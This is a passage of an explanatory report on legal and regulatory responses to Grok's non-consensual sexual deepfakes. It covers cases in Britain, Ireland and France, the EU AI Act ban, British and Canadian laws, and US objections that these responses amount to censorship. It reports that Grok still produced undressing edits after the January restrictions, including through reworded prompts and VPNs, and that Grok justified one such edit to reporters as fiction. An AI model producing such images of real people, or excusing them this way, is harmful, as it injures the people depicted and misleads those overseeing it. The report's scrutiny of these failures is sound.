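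Asato hopes other victims will join her. That would be slow, because the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021, in a case against Google, that people claiming compensation for data breaches generally have to prove their own damage. Even if Asato wins damages, thousands of other women would not automatically receive anything. xAI took almost five months to file its defence, and no trial date appears to be public.

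### Police cases in Ireland

Irish police had opened 244 investigations into Grok images by March 2026. These are ordinary criminal cases in which detectives try to identify who requested or shared a particular picture. A conviction would punish that user but would not require xAI to change anything.

The number is high compared with the 17 complaints that Malaysia's regulator had recorded by 22 January, since Malaysia has about six times as many people. But the two figures cover different periods and count different things, so they reflect how people report abuse more than how many victims each country has. An investigation also does not mean that police have confirmed a crime.

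Ireland's 2020 law on intimate images covers fakes because it includes pictures that purport to show a person's body. It also covers pictures of someone in underwear but does not mention swimwear, so a bikini edit may fall outside it. The law prohibits sharing a picture but not making one. This makes little difference for the @Grok account, which published the pictures it made, but a good deal for the standalone app, where users could make pictures without sharing them. Police have a stronger case when the picture shows a child, because Irish law on child sexual abuse images also covers computer-generated ones.

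XIUC is in Dublin and an Irish court can order it to identify an account, which helps detectives there. To identify a user of the standalone app, they would probably need help from the United States, where xAI keeps its records. No convictions from these cases appear to be public.

### The French criminal inquiry

French prosecutors are investigating the companies and the people who ran them. Much of the inquiry has nothing to do with undressing people in images, because it began in January 2025, almost a year before the surge in Grok images.

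| Suspicion | Connection with Grok's deepfakes |
| --- | --- |
| Abuse of X's algorithm and fraudulent extraction of data | None, and it predates them |
| Denial of crimes against humanity | Concerns Grok's posts about the Holocaust |
| Complicity in holding and distributing child sexual abuse images | Partial, since X also hosts material that users upload |
| Sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented | Direct |

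On 2 January 2026, two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, reported Grok's deepfakes to the Paris prosecutors. Government ministers made their own referral the same day. According to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, the prosecutors added the matter to the existing inquiry and noted that the offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. French courts can fine a company five times as much as a person, so a company could face a €300,000 fine, the same amount xAI would owe after three days of non-compliance with the Dutch order.

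French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February with Europol, the EU's police agency. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk Amid AI Chatbot* (2026) listed the deepfakes among the suspected offences, alongside the promotion of far-right content. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026) says prosecutors widened the case to deepfakes only after the search, but their statement of 2 January shows they had already done so. A search can produce internal messages that a company would not hand over willingly, though the most useful ones about Grok's design are probably in California.

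The prosecutors invited Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, but neither came. Yaccarino had left X in July 2025, five months before the surge, so her summons makes more sense for the older suspicions. She was still in charge in May 2025, when users first had Grok undress women, but a case against her over the events of January would be very weak.

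Despite Musk's absence, the prosecutors announced on 7 May that they had passed the inquiry to investigating judges, who are independent of them and have wider powers. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp., xAI and the companies' parent under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In France this step requires serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in an offence, but it is not a decision to hold a trial. If Musk ignores a summons from the judges, they can issue a warrant that has the same legal effect as placing him under formal investigation.

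On 17 March Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, sent two reports to American authorities. One, to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, concerned possible market manipulation. The prosecutors appear to suspect that someone deliberately fuelled the controversy over Grok's deepfakes to raise the value of X and xAI.

The timing partly supports this theory, because Grok's output surged after Musk's bikini post and SpaceX took over the companies about a month later. Heavy use of Grok in January could have made xAI look more valuable. But xAI restricted the public image tool twice before the deal, which would be odd if it was trying to inflate its usage figures. Carelessness and a desire to provoke would also explain these events. The prosecutors would need messages that link the images to the companies' valuation, and they have not published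 any.

Prosecutors can win the deepfake case without proving that motive. To prove complicity under French law, they must show that the companies knowingly helped users commit the offence. Press reports from May 2025 onwards are useful evidence of what the companies knew, and so are the complaints that X received while Grok was still posting the pictures. According to Reuters, Musk called the inquiry politically motivated in July 2025, before it covered the deepfakes.

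In a book published on 2 September, Brousse called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. The prosecutors had already asked for this in May, but the book may help Musk's lawyers portray her as biased. The investigating judges decide whether to grant the request, and by early December they did not appear to have placed Musk or any of the companies under formal investigation, or to have issued a warrant.

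## New bans on AI tools that undress people

The courts and regulators that acted against Grok in 2026 mostly relied on existing laws, while legislators worked on new ones. The EU banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or CSAM, Britain introduced a new offence and new duties for platforms, and Canadian MPs widened a bill on intimate images.

### What a law can forbid

A law against sexual deepfakes can forbid four different things:

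- sharing an image;
- making an image, even if nobody else sees it;
- supplying a tool built for the purpose, such as an undressing app;
- supplying a general tool without adequate safeguards.

Bans on making or sharing sexual deepfakes apply mainly to users, like the strangers who altered the student's bar photo. A ban on purpose-built tools applies to companies but probably wouldn't cover xAI, which sells Grok as a general assistant. To cover xAI, a legislature needs a rule about safeguards, and so far only the EU clearly has one in force.

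| Measure | Sharing | Making | Purpose-built tool | General tool | Position in early December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU: AI Act, Article 5 | No | Professional users only | Yes | Yes, if safeguards are inadequate | Applies since 2 December |
| UK: creation offence | No | Yes | No | No | In force since 6 February |
| UK: nudification ban | No | No | Yes | Probably not | Unclear whether in force |
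| UK: chatbot duties | No | No | Possibly | Yes | Promised in February, not known to apply |
| UK: Ofcom's image-matching measure | Yes | No | No | No | In force since 30 September |
| Canada: Bill C-16 | Yes | No | No | No | Unclear whether it has become law |

### The European ban

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to add two bans to Article 5, which lists prohibited uses of AI. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

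A company breaks the ban if it puts a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such material. It can also break the ban with a general tool, but only if two conditions hold:

1. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

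The ban also covers "deployers", which the AI Act defines as people or organisations using AI for more than purely personal activity, if they use a system to make such material. A stranger who uses AI to undress a student in a photo for fun therefore probably doesn't break the AI Act, though he may be committing a crime under national law. The EU directive on violence against women requires member countries to criminalise such fakes by 2027. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) quotes the directive as covering making a fake and "subsequently making accessible to the public", so the directive wouldn't cover a picture he kept to himself.

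The European Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it, and did not include a ban. In January, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Commission was considering an explicit ban on AI-generated sexual images of this kind, European Newsroom reported. In February, Ireland told the other governments that it supported adding a ban through the omnibus but asked for careful drafting, according to comments published by the Council of the EU (2026).

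The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 13 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Parliament followed on 26 March, the day the Amsterdam judge ruled against xAI. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the vote as 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. Negotiators agreed a joint text on 7 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57. The European Parliament's *AI Act* reports 174 abstentions in that vote, which covered the whole package, including the delays, so the count is a poor measure of support for the ban. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and companies had until 2 December to comply.

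The scandal appears to have been the main cause of this ban. The regulation does not name Grok, and undressing apps had been around for years, but two months before Virkkunen spoke, the Commission had seen no need for a ban. Legislators were able to finish within six months because they could add the ban to the omnibus, which was already going through Parliament. A separate law would probably have taken much longer.

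### Would Grok break the ban?

Grok is a general tool with partial safeguards, so whether the bans cover it depends on what it still produces and how hard xAI tries to prevent such images.

The European Union's ban was prompted by the Grok scandal but misses much of what Grok posted in January, including most bikini edits. It excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed". Seck and Maier, who work at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, warned in March that the drafts would miss many of Grok's images for this reason. The first edit of the student's photo would be lawful under the final text. The second, which reduced her bikini to almost nothing, might not be, because the regulation counts exposed buttocks as intimate parts. The University of Oxford comment describes Grok images of women in bikinis who were tied up,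 gagged or covered in blood. The ban would cover those images only if a court considered the scene sexually explicit.

The exclusion protects lawful products such as apps that let shoppers try on clothes. But the EU could have protected these apps by relying on consent, since a shopper who uploads her own photo has agreed to the edit. Defining which bikini pictures are sexual would have been harder, and a vague definition would have given xAI more to dispute in court.

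The regulation counts a nude or explicit picture of a real person as realistic if the person's face or body looks credible, whatever the scene. xAI's argument against Jess Asato that the images of her were "implausible" would therefore be a poor defence under the regulation.

A regulator would struggle to show that making such pictures is Grok's intended purpose. Under the AI Act, intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies in its instructions and marketing. xAI's terms prohibit non-consensual images, and the company advertised spicy mode for adult content in general, not for undressing real people.

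The conditions for general tools fit Grok better. xAI could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable after the press reports of May 2025. It could dispute whether the misuse is reproducible, since the companies said in Amsterdam that Grok had refused the prompts Offlimits used, and the regulation does not specify how often a prompt must work. But xAI could not blame every failure on "adversarial users", because providers have to plan for foreseeable ways around their filters, and rewording a request is not a significant technical modification.

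The main dispute would be over whether Grok's safeguards are adequate. The safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. This standard is less strict than the attorneys general's request for a Grok that could not make the images at all. It is also more realistic, because no safeguard can stop every such image, as Seck and Maier point out. They criticised the drafts for not explaining what would be enough. The final text lists examples of safeguards, including refusal training, content filters and abuse detection, but does not define how effective they must be.

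xAI can point to its screening of prompts and finished images. Its weakness is the word "demonstrably", because the companies gave Canada's privacy commissioner little evidence of how well their changes had worked. A regulator could compare Grok with other image generators. Vergnolle cites a court complaint that Grok lacked "industry-standard guardrails", which is an accusation that nobody has yet proved.

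The new regulation also weakens the excuse the companies gave in Amsterdam for not testing prompts with children's ages, because it allows legitimate testing for CSAM, but only in countries whose law provides a defence for such testing.

Finally, xAI must correct misuse that people report. Its policy page, *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), offers a removal process that covers generated images. In June, after questions about deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, the pictures disappeared from the site and X took down the links to them, according to IBTimes UK. NBC had published a similar report in April, and X had responded that it prohibited such images. Removing the pictures helps the women in them but doesn't fix the tool. Reporters found the same problem twice in about two months, which suggests that xAI had not fixed it after the first report.

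The June pictures predate the ban, so a regulator would need evidence from 2 December onwards. Given how many warnings xAI has had, it is probably in breach if ordinary prompts still produce nude pictures of real people, but probably not if they only produce pictures of them in bikinis.

### Who enforces the ban

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A group with a turnover of €15 billion could face a fine of up to €1.05 billion.

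Only the Commission's AI Office can enforce the ban against Grok's provider. The office supervises chatbots whose maker also develops the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large platforms. The first category also includes Grok's standalone app, which the DSA case does not cover. The AI Office can demand access to a system, inspect premises in the EU and order changes, but it must issue preliminary findings before it decides that a company broke the law. A case could therefore take as long as one under the DSA.

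The AI Office may also have to gather some evidence again, because under the EU regulation, authorities can use information from a DSA case to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees. xAI would have little reason to agree if the Commission already holds damaging documents about Grok.

National authorities supervise most other undressing tools, and not all of them are ready. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that, in the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework to enforce it. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) cites research for Green MEPs which found that nine of the ten leading undressing websites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide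 in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". It was too soon that afternoon to judge the regulators, but most of these sites had not complied voluntarily, though they had known the date for months.

Small sites are hard to pursue, so the Commission also questioned the companies that lead people to them. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google's and Apple's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of undressing apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made these requests under the DSA, which is older than the ban.

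*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends going further, with duties for app stores, payment providers and web hosts. The researchers searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and linked 50 of them to deepfake pornography, including about one in six female MEPs. The 50 include MEPs whose names appeared only in search results or beside a link to an undressing app. The researchers found manipulated images still online of eight MEPs, all women, and found that most of the harm was on small sites, often offshore, where the DSA's strongest duties do not apply.

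The European Commission says that people and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, so victims do not have to wait for the AI Office. Groups like Offlimits may therefore be able to use the ban against xAI, although the Commission's guidelines on it are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

### Britain's offences and duties

In June 2025, before the scandal, Britain's Parliament passed a law against creating intimate images without consent, section 138 of the Data (Use and Access) Act. Iptegrity's *Grok AI images* pointed out that ministers had not yet brought it into force when Grok's output surged. They did so on 6 February, probably because of the scandal.

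The offence is much easier to apply to the person who requests the image than to the company whose software makes it. A prosecutor charging xAI would have to show that the company itself intentionally created an image of a specific woman it knew nothing about.

The government's planned ban on nudification tools targets suppliers. Ministers announced it in December 2025, days before the "Edit Image" button appeared, so it cannot have been a response to the surge. They said it would cover tools designed to make non-consensual intimate images, a description that fits undressing apps but probably not Grok. In May, Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* described the ban as still to come. It is unclear whether the ban was in force by early December.

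The plan for chatbots was more of a response to Grok. Within two weeks of Ofcom explaining the limits of its powers over the standalone app, the government promised to make all chatbot providers follow the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would apply to general tools, as the EU ban does, and could close the gap in Ofcom's powers. The change does not appear to have taken effect by early December.

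In its autumn measure on images that people share, Ofcom recommends that certain platforms use hash matching, in which software turns a known image into a digital fingerprint and checks uploads against it. Ofcom recommends the StopNCII database, which lets a victim make the fingerprint on her own phone without sending the picture to anyone.

The measure would have helped the student only after she had found the fake. A new Grok picture has no fingerprint in the database, so the software can't recognise it the first time someone posts it. The software could stop others from reposting the picture, but only if the platform had judged it illegal.

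Ofcom first consulted on hash matching in June 2025, according to MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026). In February it said it would fast-track the decision, citing the urgent need to protect women and girls online. It confirmed the measure in its *Statement* (2026) on 18 May, ahead of the rest of the package. Platforms can use a method other than hash matching if they prove it works as well. Three weeks before the measure took effect on 30 September, Ofcom opened a programme to check whether platforms were complying. The scandal probably brought the measure forward by some months, but Ofcom had already designed it.

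Britain has also changed the law to require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report, the same deadline as in the US Take It Down Act. Ofcom planned to consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect this.

### Canada's Bill C-16

On 9 December 2025, two weeks before the "Edit Image" button appeared, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-16 in response to deepfakes in general. The bill extends the crime of sharing intimate images without consent to realistic fakes. That crime originally covered images of people who were nude, exposed or engaged in explicit sexual activity, so most bikini edits would have remained legal.

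MPs then amended the bill to cover "nearly nude" images, though a wider proposal failed. The scandal probably influenced this amendment more than any other part of the bill, because the amendment covers the kind of picture that Grok had made common. The second edit of the student's photo looks nearly nude by any ordinary meaning. The first edit, which shows a normal bikini, is less certain, and a court may have to decide. It is unclear whether the bill had become law by early December.

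The Canadian wording covers more images than the EU ban but does far less to regulate companies. It applies to someone who knowingly shares an image, so it doesn't require xAI to build better filters, and it doesn't stop a user from making an image in the app and keeping it.

### New laws or better enforcement?

Vergnolle questions whether the EU should add rules when it could enforce the ones it has. CSAM is the most clearly illegal content, so if regulators can't act decisively against it, she sees little hope for harder cases. The University of Oxford comment makes a similar point about Britain, where X appeared not to have met its existing duties.

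Existing law did not clearly reach the companies that build the tools. Seck and Maier note that the DSA can do little about a standalone undressing app. Before the amendment, the AI Act required companies to label deepfakes, which does little to help the person depicted. A code of practice for the most powerful AI models also mentioned intimate images as a risk, but let developers decide whether to assess it.

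This reply is strong for Britain, whose Online Safety Act did not fully cover the standalone Grok app. It is weaker for the EU, where the Amsterdam judge had already used the GDPR, a 2016 law, in an order against xAI itself. The order also covers partial undressing, which probably includes bikini edits that the new ban allows.

The GDPR does not cover images of invented children, and it is hard to use against the developers of models that people run on their own computers. The AI Act's new ban covers both, so it adds protection against CSAM and downloadable tools. But enforcing the GDPR would do more than the new ban to help a woman whose photo Grok has edited to show her in a bikini.

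## The censorship objection and pressure from Washington

Elon Musk and several US officials described the European response to Grok as censorship. The dispute began in the second week of January, when British ministers raised the possibility of blocking all of X, and the US Justice Department later became involved.

### The threat to block X

A few days before Ofcom opened its investigation, Prime Minister Keir Starmer called the images disgusting and unlawful. He said he had asked for "all options to be on the table", according to JOE's *US politician threatens to sanction Keir Starmer if he bans X*. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, promised Ofcom the government's full support if it sought to block X.

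Musk replied that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". The Independent's *US warns UK against ‘Russia-style’ ban on Musk’s X* reported that he also responded to a chart of arrests over online posts by asking why the government was "so fascist". He complained that Britain was singling out his platform even though other AI tools could edit pictures in the same way.

Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called any move against X "a political war against Elon Musk and free speech", according to City AM's *UK threatened with sanctions if Starmer blocks Musk’s X*. She said she would push legislation to sanction Starmer and "Britain as a whole" if he banned X, modelled on the US response to Brazil's dispute with the platform. A longer version of her statement, in Foundation for Freedom Online's *UK Government Seeks Joint Canada-Australia-UK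 Ban on X*, lists tariffs, visa revocations and sanctions on officials.

Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under-secretary for public diplomacy, accused Britain of considering "a Russia-style X ban, to protect them from bikini images". The Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk's X* reported that she told the broadcaster GB News on 13 January that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X.

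Starmer's spokesperson said "I don't accept that at all" when asked whether the threat to block X was an attack on free speech. In *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*, Nolan (2026) quotes Nick Anstead of the London School of Economics, who noticed ministers stressing that the decision was Ofcom's. Anstead expected the reason for the dispute to "get lost in the debate".

The comparison with Russia is fair about the effect on users, who would lose access to everything on X, but not about the reason or the procedure. Russia blocked Twitter in 2022 to control what people read about its invasion of Ukraine, whereas Ofcom would have to persuade a court that X was still breaking the law and that a block was proportionate. Techdirt, a technology blog, added in *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation* that the United States had also moved to ban a foreign app.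 That law, aimed at TikTok, concerned Chinese ownership rather than users' posts, but it still means US officials have to consider the purpose of a platform ban before calling it censorship.

### The argument

Musk, Luna and Rogers didn't set out one shared argument, but their statements fit together as follows:

1. Foreign regulators use online safety laws to control lawful speech.
2. The cases over Grok are an example.
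3. The US government should resist when foreign governments do this to American companies.

Lorcan Price, a lawyer who testified to the House Judiciary Committee, warned of a "sustained attack" on companies that uphold free speech and cited the proceedings that the European Commission opened against X in January.

### Do safety laws restrict lawful speech?

Rogers gave the fullest defence of this claim in Semafor's interview *Undersecretary Sarah Rogers on free speech, Europe’s tech crackdown* (2026). She argued that vague duties make cautious companies restrict too much, because they fear a fine for leaving something up. For example, she said platforms had censored speeches in the British Parliament because the content appeared to trigger duties under the Online Safety Act. She also argued that a large market's rules spread to other countries. Britain doesn't require bottle caps to stay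 attached to bottles, but its caps are attached because the EU requires it.

Both concerns are reasonable. EFF raises the first about an American law, the Take It Down Act, so it doesn't reflect prejudice against Europe. The Amsterdam order against xAI illustrates the second, because the simplest way for xAI to comply with a ruling about Dutch residents is to refuse the edits everywhere.

Ofcom's powers also cover illegal hate and terrorist content. In October it was still concerned about how X handled this content, although X had become faster at responding, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). People disagree far more about what counts as illegal hate than about whether a woman agreed to be undressed in a Grok picture, so someone can support the Grok investigation and still distrust the law behind it.

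Republican staff in Congress went much further. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) accuses the Commission of having enough control over online speech worldwide to "comprehensively suppress narratives" that threaten its power. That is hard to reconcile with Rogers's view that X suppresses fewer opinions under Musk than Twitter had since about 2014. X has been subject to the DSA's strictest duties since 2023, so the Commission either has far from comprehensive control or has made little use of it.

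The Commission also acts against companies that aren't American. Its fines against Temu and AliExpress, both Chinese-owned, were larger than the one against X. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in February the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. Rogers also objects that even a neutral rule can become censorship if regulators enforce it selectively. She cited the duty to give researchers data, which she said favoured left-wing groups. That would be a good reason to challenge how regulators choose researchers, but it has little to do with Grok's images.

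### Are the Grok cases an example?

Even those who raise the censorship objection oppose sexualised images of children. Rogers called making them "pretty unacceptable, disgusting behavior" and said the United States and the EU agreed that such images should not exist but disagreed about enforcement. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that Vice President JD Vance had agreed with him that manipulated images of women and children were "entirely unacceptable". This is Lammy's account of a private conversation, but it would be a notable concession from Vance, who frequently criticises European online safety laws.

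American law also restricts sexual images of adults made without their consent, including through the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed. Republican attorneys general from states such as Utah and Kansas joined Democrats in asking xAI to make Grok incapable of producing these images. It is hard to call a British regulator's pursuit of the same aim censorship without saying the same of their request.

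Rogers thought images of adults were "a bit more complicated" because of the tradition of political cartoons. She said much of what Grok made was distasteful, but the First Amendment might still protect it. She has a point about bikini edits, which the American act mostly doesn't cover. A picture of a prime minister in a bikini can be satire, and a strict filter would probably refuse it. But the student whose bar photo strangers altered was not a public figure, and nobody was making a political point about her.

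The objection also depends on which country's law decides what is "lawful". Editing a photo to put a woman in a bikini may be legal in Texas but forbidden by a court order in Amsterdam. If she lives in Utrecht and her neighbours see the picture there, Dutch law is the more natural one to apply. American objectors have a better case when a foreign rule changes what images people in Texas can make of each other, as a worldwide filter does.

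Rogers argued that existing torts (civil claims for harm) already regulate such images without banning a whole platform. Jess Asato's lawsuit against xAI is such a claim, and Starmer told the House of Commons in June that he was "100% behind" it, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). So the British government also supported this milder approach. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and few victims can afford to sue a company owned by SpaceX.

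Only a block on X fits the objectors' charge of censorship well, because it would have cut off access to millions of lawful posts to stop one function of the service. Britain never imposed one, and even the three Southeast Asian governments that blocked Grok did not block the rest of X. The objection does not apply to the investigations, the privacy findings or the Dutch order, because they concern how companies build and run an image tool.

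### What Washington did

The US campaign against European platform rules began before the Grok scandal. Lima-Strong and Jahangir (2025), in *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations*, described pressure through trade talks, diplomacy and congressional investigations in August 2025. Three of the six later steps in the table concerned Grok at least in part.

| When | Step | Did it concern Grok? | Known result |
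| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Entry bans on five Europeans accused of pressing tech firms to censor Americans | No | Imposed |
| January 2026 | Luna's threat of sanctions | Yes, if Britain banned X | No sanctions known |
| January | Rogers's warning, with travel bans reportedly under consideration | Yes, if Britain banned X | No travel bans known |
| April | Justice Department's reported refusal to help French prosecutors | Partly | Inquiry continued |
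| July | Lawmakers' request for a trade investigation | No | No investigation known |
| August to September | Justice Department's request to support X in court | No | No ruling on the request known |

One of the five people barred in December was Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH. A month later his organisation published its estimate of Grok's sexualised images. The ban came too early to be a response to that estimate, but it showed other researchers that they might also be barred for criticising American platforms.

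The threats against Britain in January may have gone beyond travel sanctions. US officials had reportedly drawn up plans to subpoena Ofcom staff who entered the United States and question them about censoring an American company, according to Eastern Eye's *US warns of travel sanctions for UK officials over potential X ban*. There is no sign that they carried out these plans.

The trade threats concerned much larger sums. In July, a group of US lawmakers asked Trump to open an investigation into the DSA and the EU's competition rules for large platforms under Section 301, a trade law that can lead to tariffs. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reported that the Commission has consistently rejected their claim that the rules are unfair to American firms. According to ITdaily's *US*, Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, wanted Europe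 either to prove that its rules didn't penalise American companies or restrict their speech, or to change them.

### The refusal to help France

The most direct American step in a Grok case came in April, when the Justice Department refused to assist French prosecutors two days before they were due to question Musk, according to The Wall Street Journal. CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026) reported that the department, in a two-page letter, accused France of using criminal law to regulate "a public square for the free expression of ideas". The Paris prosecutors said they did not know of the letter and that the French judiciary was independent.

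An xAI official thanked the department and called the investigation "baseless", according to Brussels Signal (2026). Musk wrote, "Indeed, this needs to stop."

The censorship objection is more plausible for the French inquiry than for the other Grok cases. DW explained that the inquiry began after a lawmaker raised concerns that X's algorithm was biased and could distort public debate. A criminal investigation into how a platform ranks political posts is a real risk to free speech. But the inquiry also covers sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse images, which American law punishes too. The Justice Department could have offered to help with that part of the inquiry and refused to help with the algorithm, but if the newspaper's account of the letter is complete, it refused to help with any of it.

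Fortune (2026) reported that in March the prosecutors had also alerted the department to their theory of market manipulation. No American investigation of that theory appears to be public.

### The challenge at the EU's General Court

X appealed the €120 million DSA fine in February. ADF International, a conservative legal group supporting X in the case, describes it in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026) as the first legal challenge to a fine under the DSA.

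The US government asked to join the case on X's side. Crofts (2026), in *US government seeks to back X in Digital Services Act appeal*, reported the request on 27 August, and the Justice Department announced it on 24 September. The court must decide whether the United States has enough interest in the result. If the court lets it join, the US government can support X's case but cannot bring a separate one.

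The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) makes two legal arguments. One is that the Commission tried to regulate American companies that are not present in its territory. This argument looks weak because the DSA applies to services offered to people in the EU, and X offers its service there through a Dublin company.

The department's other argument concerns the "corporate veil", the principle that a company's owners are generally not responsible for its debts and wrongs. The Commission held Musk personally liable alongside the companies and treated businesses he controls as a single economic unit. The department objects that some of these businesses have nothing to do with X. This is a serious legal question that has little to do with censorship.

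The court's ruling on the single economic unit could matter more for Grok than for the existing fine. The DSA caps fines at 6% of turnover, so a turnover of €2 billion is enough to allow the existing €120 million fine, but a much larger one over Grok might depend on counting SpaceX's revenue. If the court rejects the single economic unit, X could also argue more easily that it isn't responsible for what xAI built.

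A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens and that it had "a solid case". He did not expect the dispute to affect trade talks, Cook and Chan reported. They also reported that the Justice Department had now intervened for a Musk company twice in three months, the first time in a pollution lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi. That suggests protecting Musk's companies may have been part of the motive, along with free speech.

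Asking a court to hear legal arguments is the easiest of these measures to defend, because European judges can reject the arguments. Luna's proposal is the hardest to defend because, even if Britain had wrongly blocked X, sanctions on the whole country would have punished millions of people who had no part in the decision, including X's British users.

### Did the pressure slow or soften a Grok case?

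No public evidence of this has emerged. Vergnolle writes that European regulators face "intense pressure" from the US administration to enforce the DSA less, but she cites no step in the Grok case that the Commission delayed or dropped because of it.

Britain's retreat from a block is the best candidate for a case where US pressure changed a government's response. Ministers discussed a block openly before Rogers's warning, and a week later she thought they "may be backing away". But during that week X had announced new limits on Grok, which made the legal test for a block harder to meet. Ofcom also opened its investigation after Luna's threat. Addressing the perception that Ofcom was slow, its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that much of its work was "highly legal, highly disputed", according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). His explanation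 doesn't rule out US influence, because a regulator would be unlikely to volunteer that it had given in to a foreign government.

The Commission opened its Grok case a month after the American entry bans. It has not issued preliminary findings since then, which is not unusual, because it took fifteen months to issue them against AliExpress, which had no comparable support from Washington. The Commission also issued findings against Meta, an American company, on 3 December. It could still be treating Musk more cautiously than Meta, but only internal documents or an official's account would show that.

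Open threats may also backfire. CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules* reports that European officials privately thought American attacks were more likely to hinder than help efforts to reduce regulation, because leaders did not want to appear to give in.

The US Justice Department's refusal may have kept French prosecutors from getting evidence, since xAI keeps its records in the United States. It was probably not the reason Musk missed his interview, which was voluntary. Lawfare saw no real chance that French police would have arrested him if he had gone. The inquiry moved on to investigating judges even though he had not attended.

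## What changed in Grok, and which responses can take credit

American pressure does not appear to have stopped any of the foreign cases. It is harder to tell whether those cases changed Grok, because a government can obtain a promise, or even a ruling, without the product changing much.

### Four kinds of outcome

The responses to Grok could produce four kinds of outcome:

- a promise, when a company says what it will do;
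- a product change, which alters what Grok produces when people use it;
- a legal finding, when a court or regulator decides that a company broke the law;
- a penalty paid, meaning money that a company has handed over.

Promises, product changes and legal findings can each happen without the others. The Philippines lifted its block in return for a promise. X restricted the @Grok account before any court or regulator had found a breach. Canada's privacy commissioner found a breach in June, but the companies still refused to suspend the image generator.

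There is no public record of any company paying a penalty over Grok's images. The largest sum reported in the press is a $530 million reserve for legal complaints, including some about Grok, which SpaceX disclosed to prospective investors in May, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) gives the figure as more than €460 million and attributes all of it to Grok, which probably overstates Grok's share. The reserve reflects what SpaceX thinks it may have to pay and suggests that it takes the complaints seriously, but no victim is known to have received any of the money.

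### Tests after the January restrictions

On 14 January, X announced that the @Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Several newsrooms then tested what Grok would still do, mostly by uploading photographs of their own reporters.

CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* reports that, in a test on 26 January, Grok edited a picture of a consenting reporter to show them in a transparent bikini. Both the free standalone app and the tool for verified users on X did this. The app did so on a device in Britain, and again when a VPN made the device appear to be in Belgium or the United States. X had promised to geoblock such pictures where they are illegal, so either the block was not working or X considered the pictures legal in all three places. X may have considered them legal in Britain because the offence of creating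 intimate images did not come into force there until eleven days after the test.

According to Grok's reply to CBS, it treated the edit as fiction because it had not identified the person in the photo. Chatbots' accounts of their own rules are unreliable, but a rule like that would protect celebrities and hardly anyone else. It would not have protected the student in the bar, whom Grok had not identified either.

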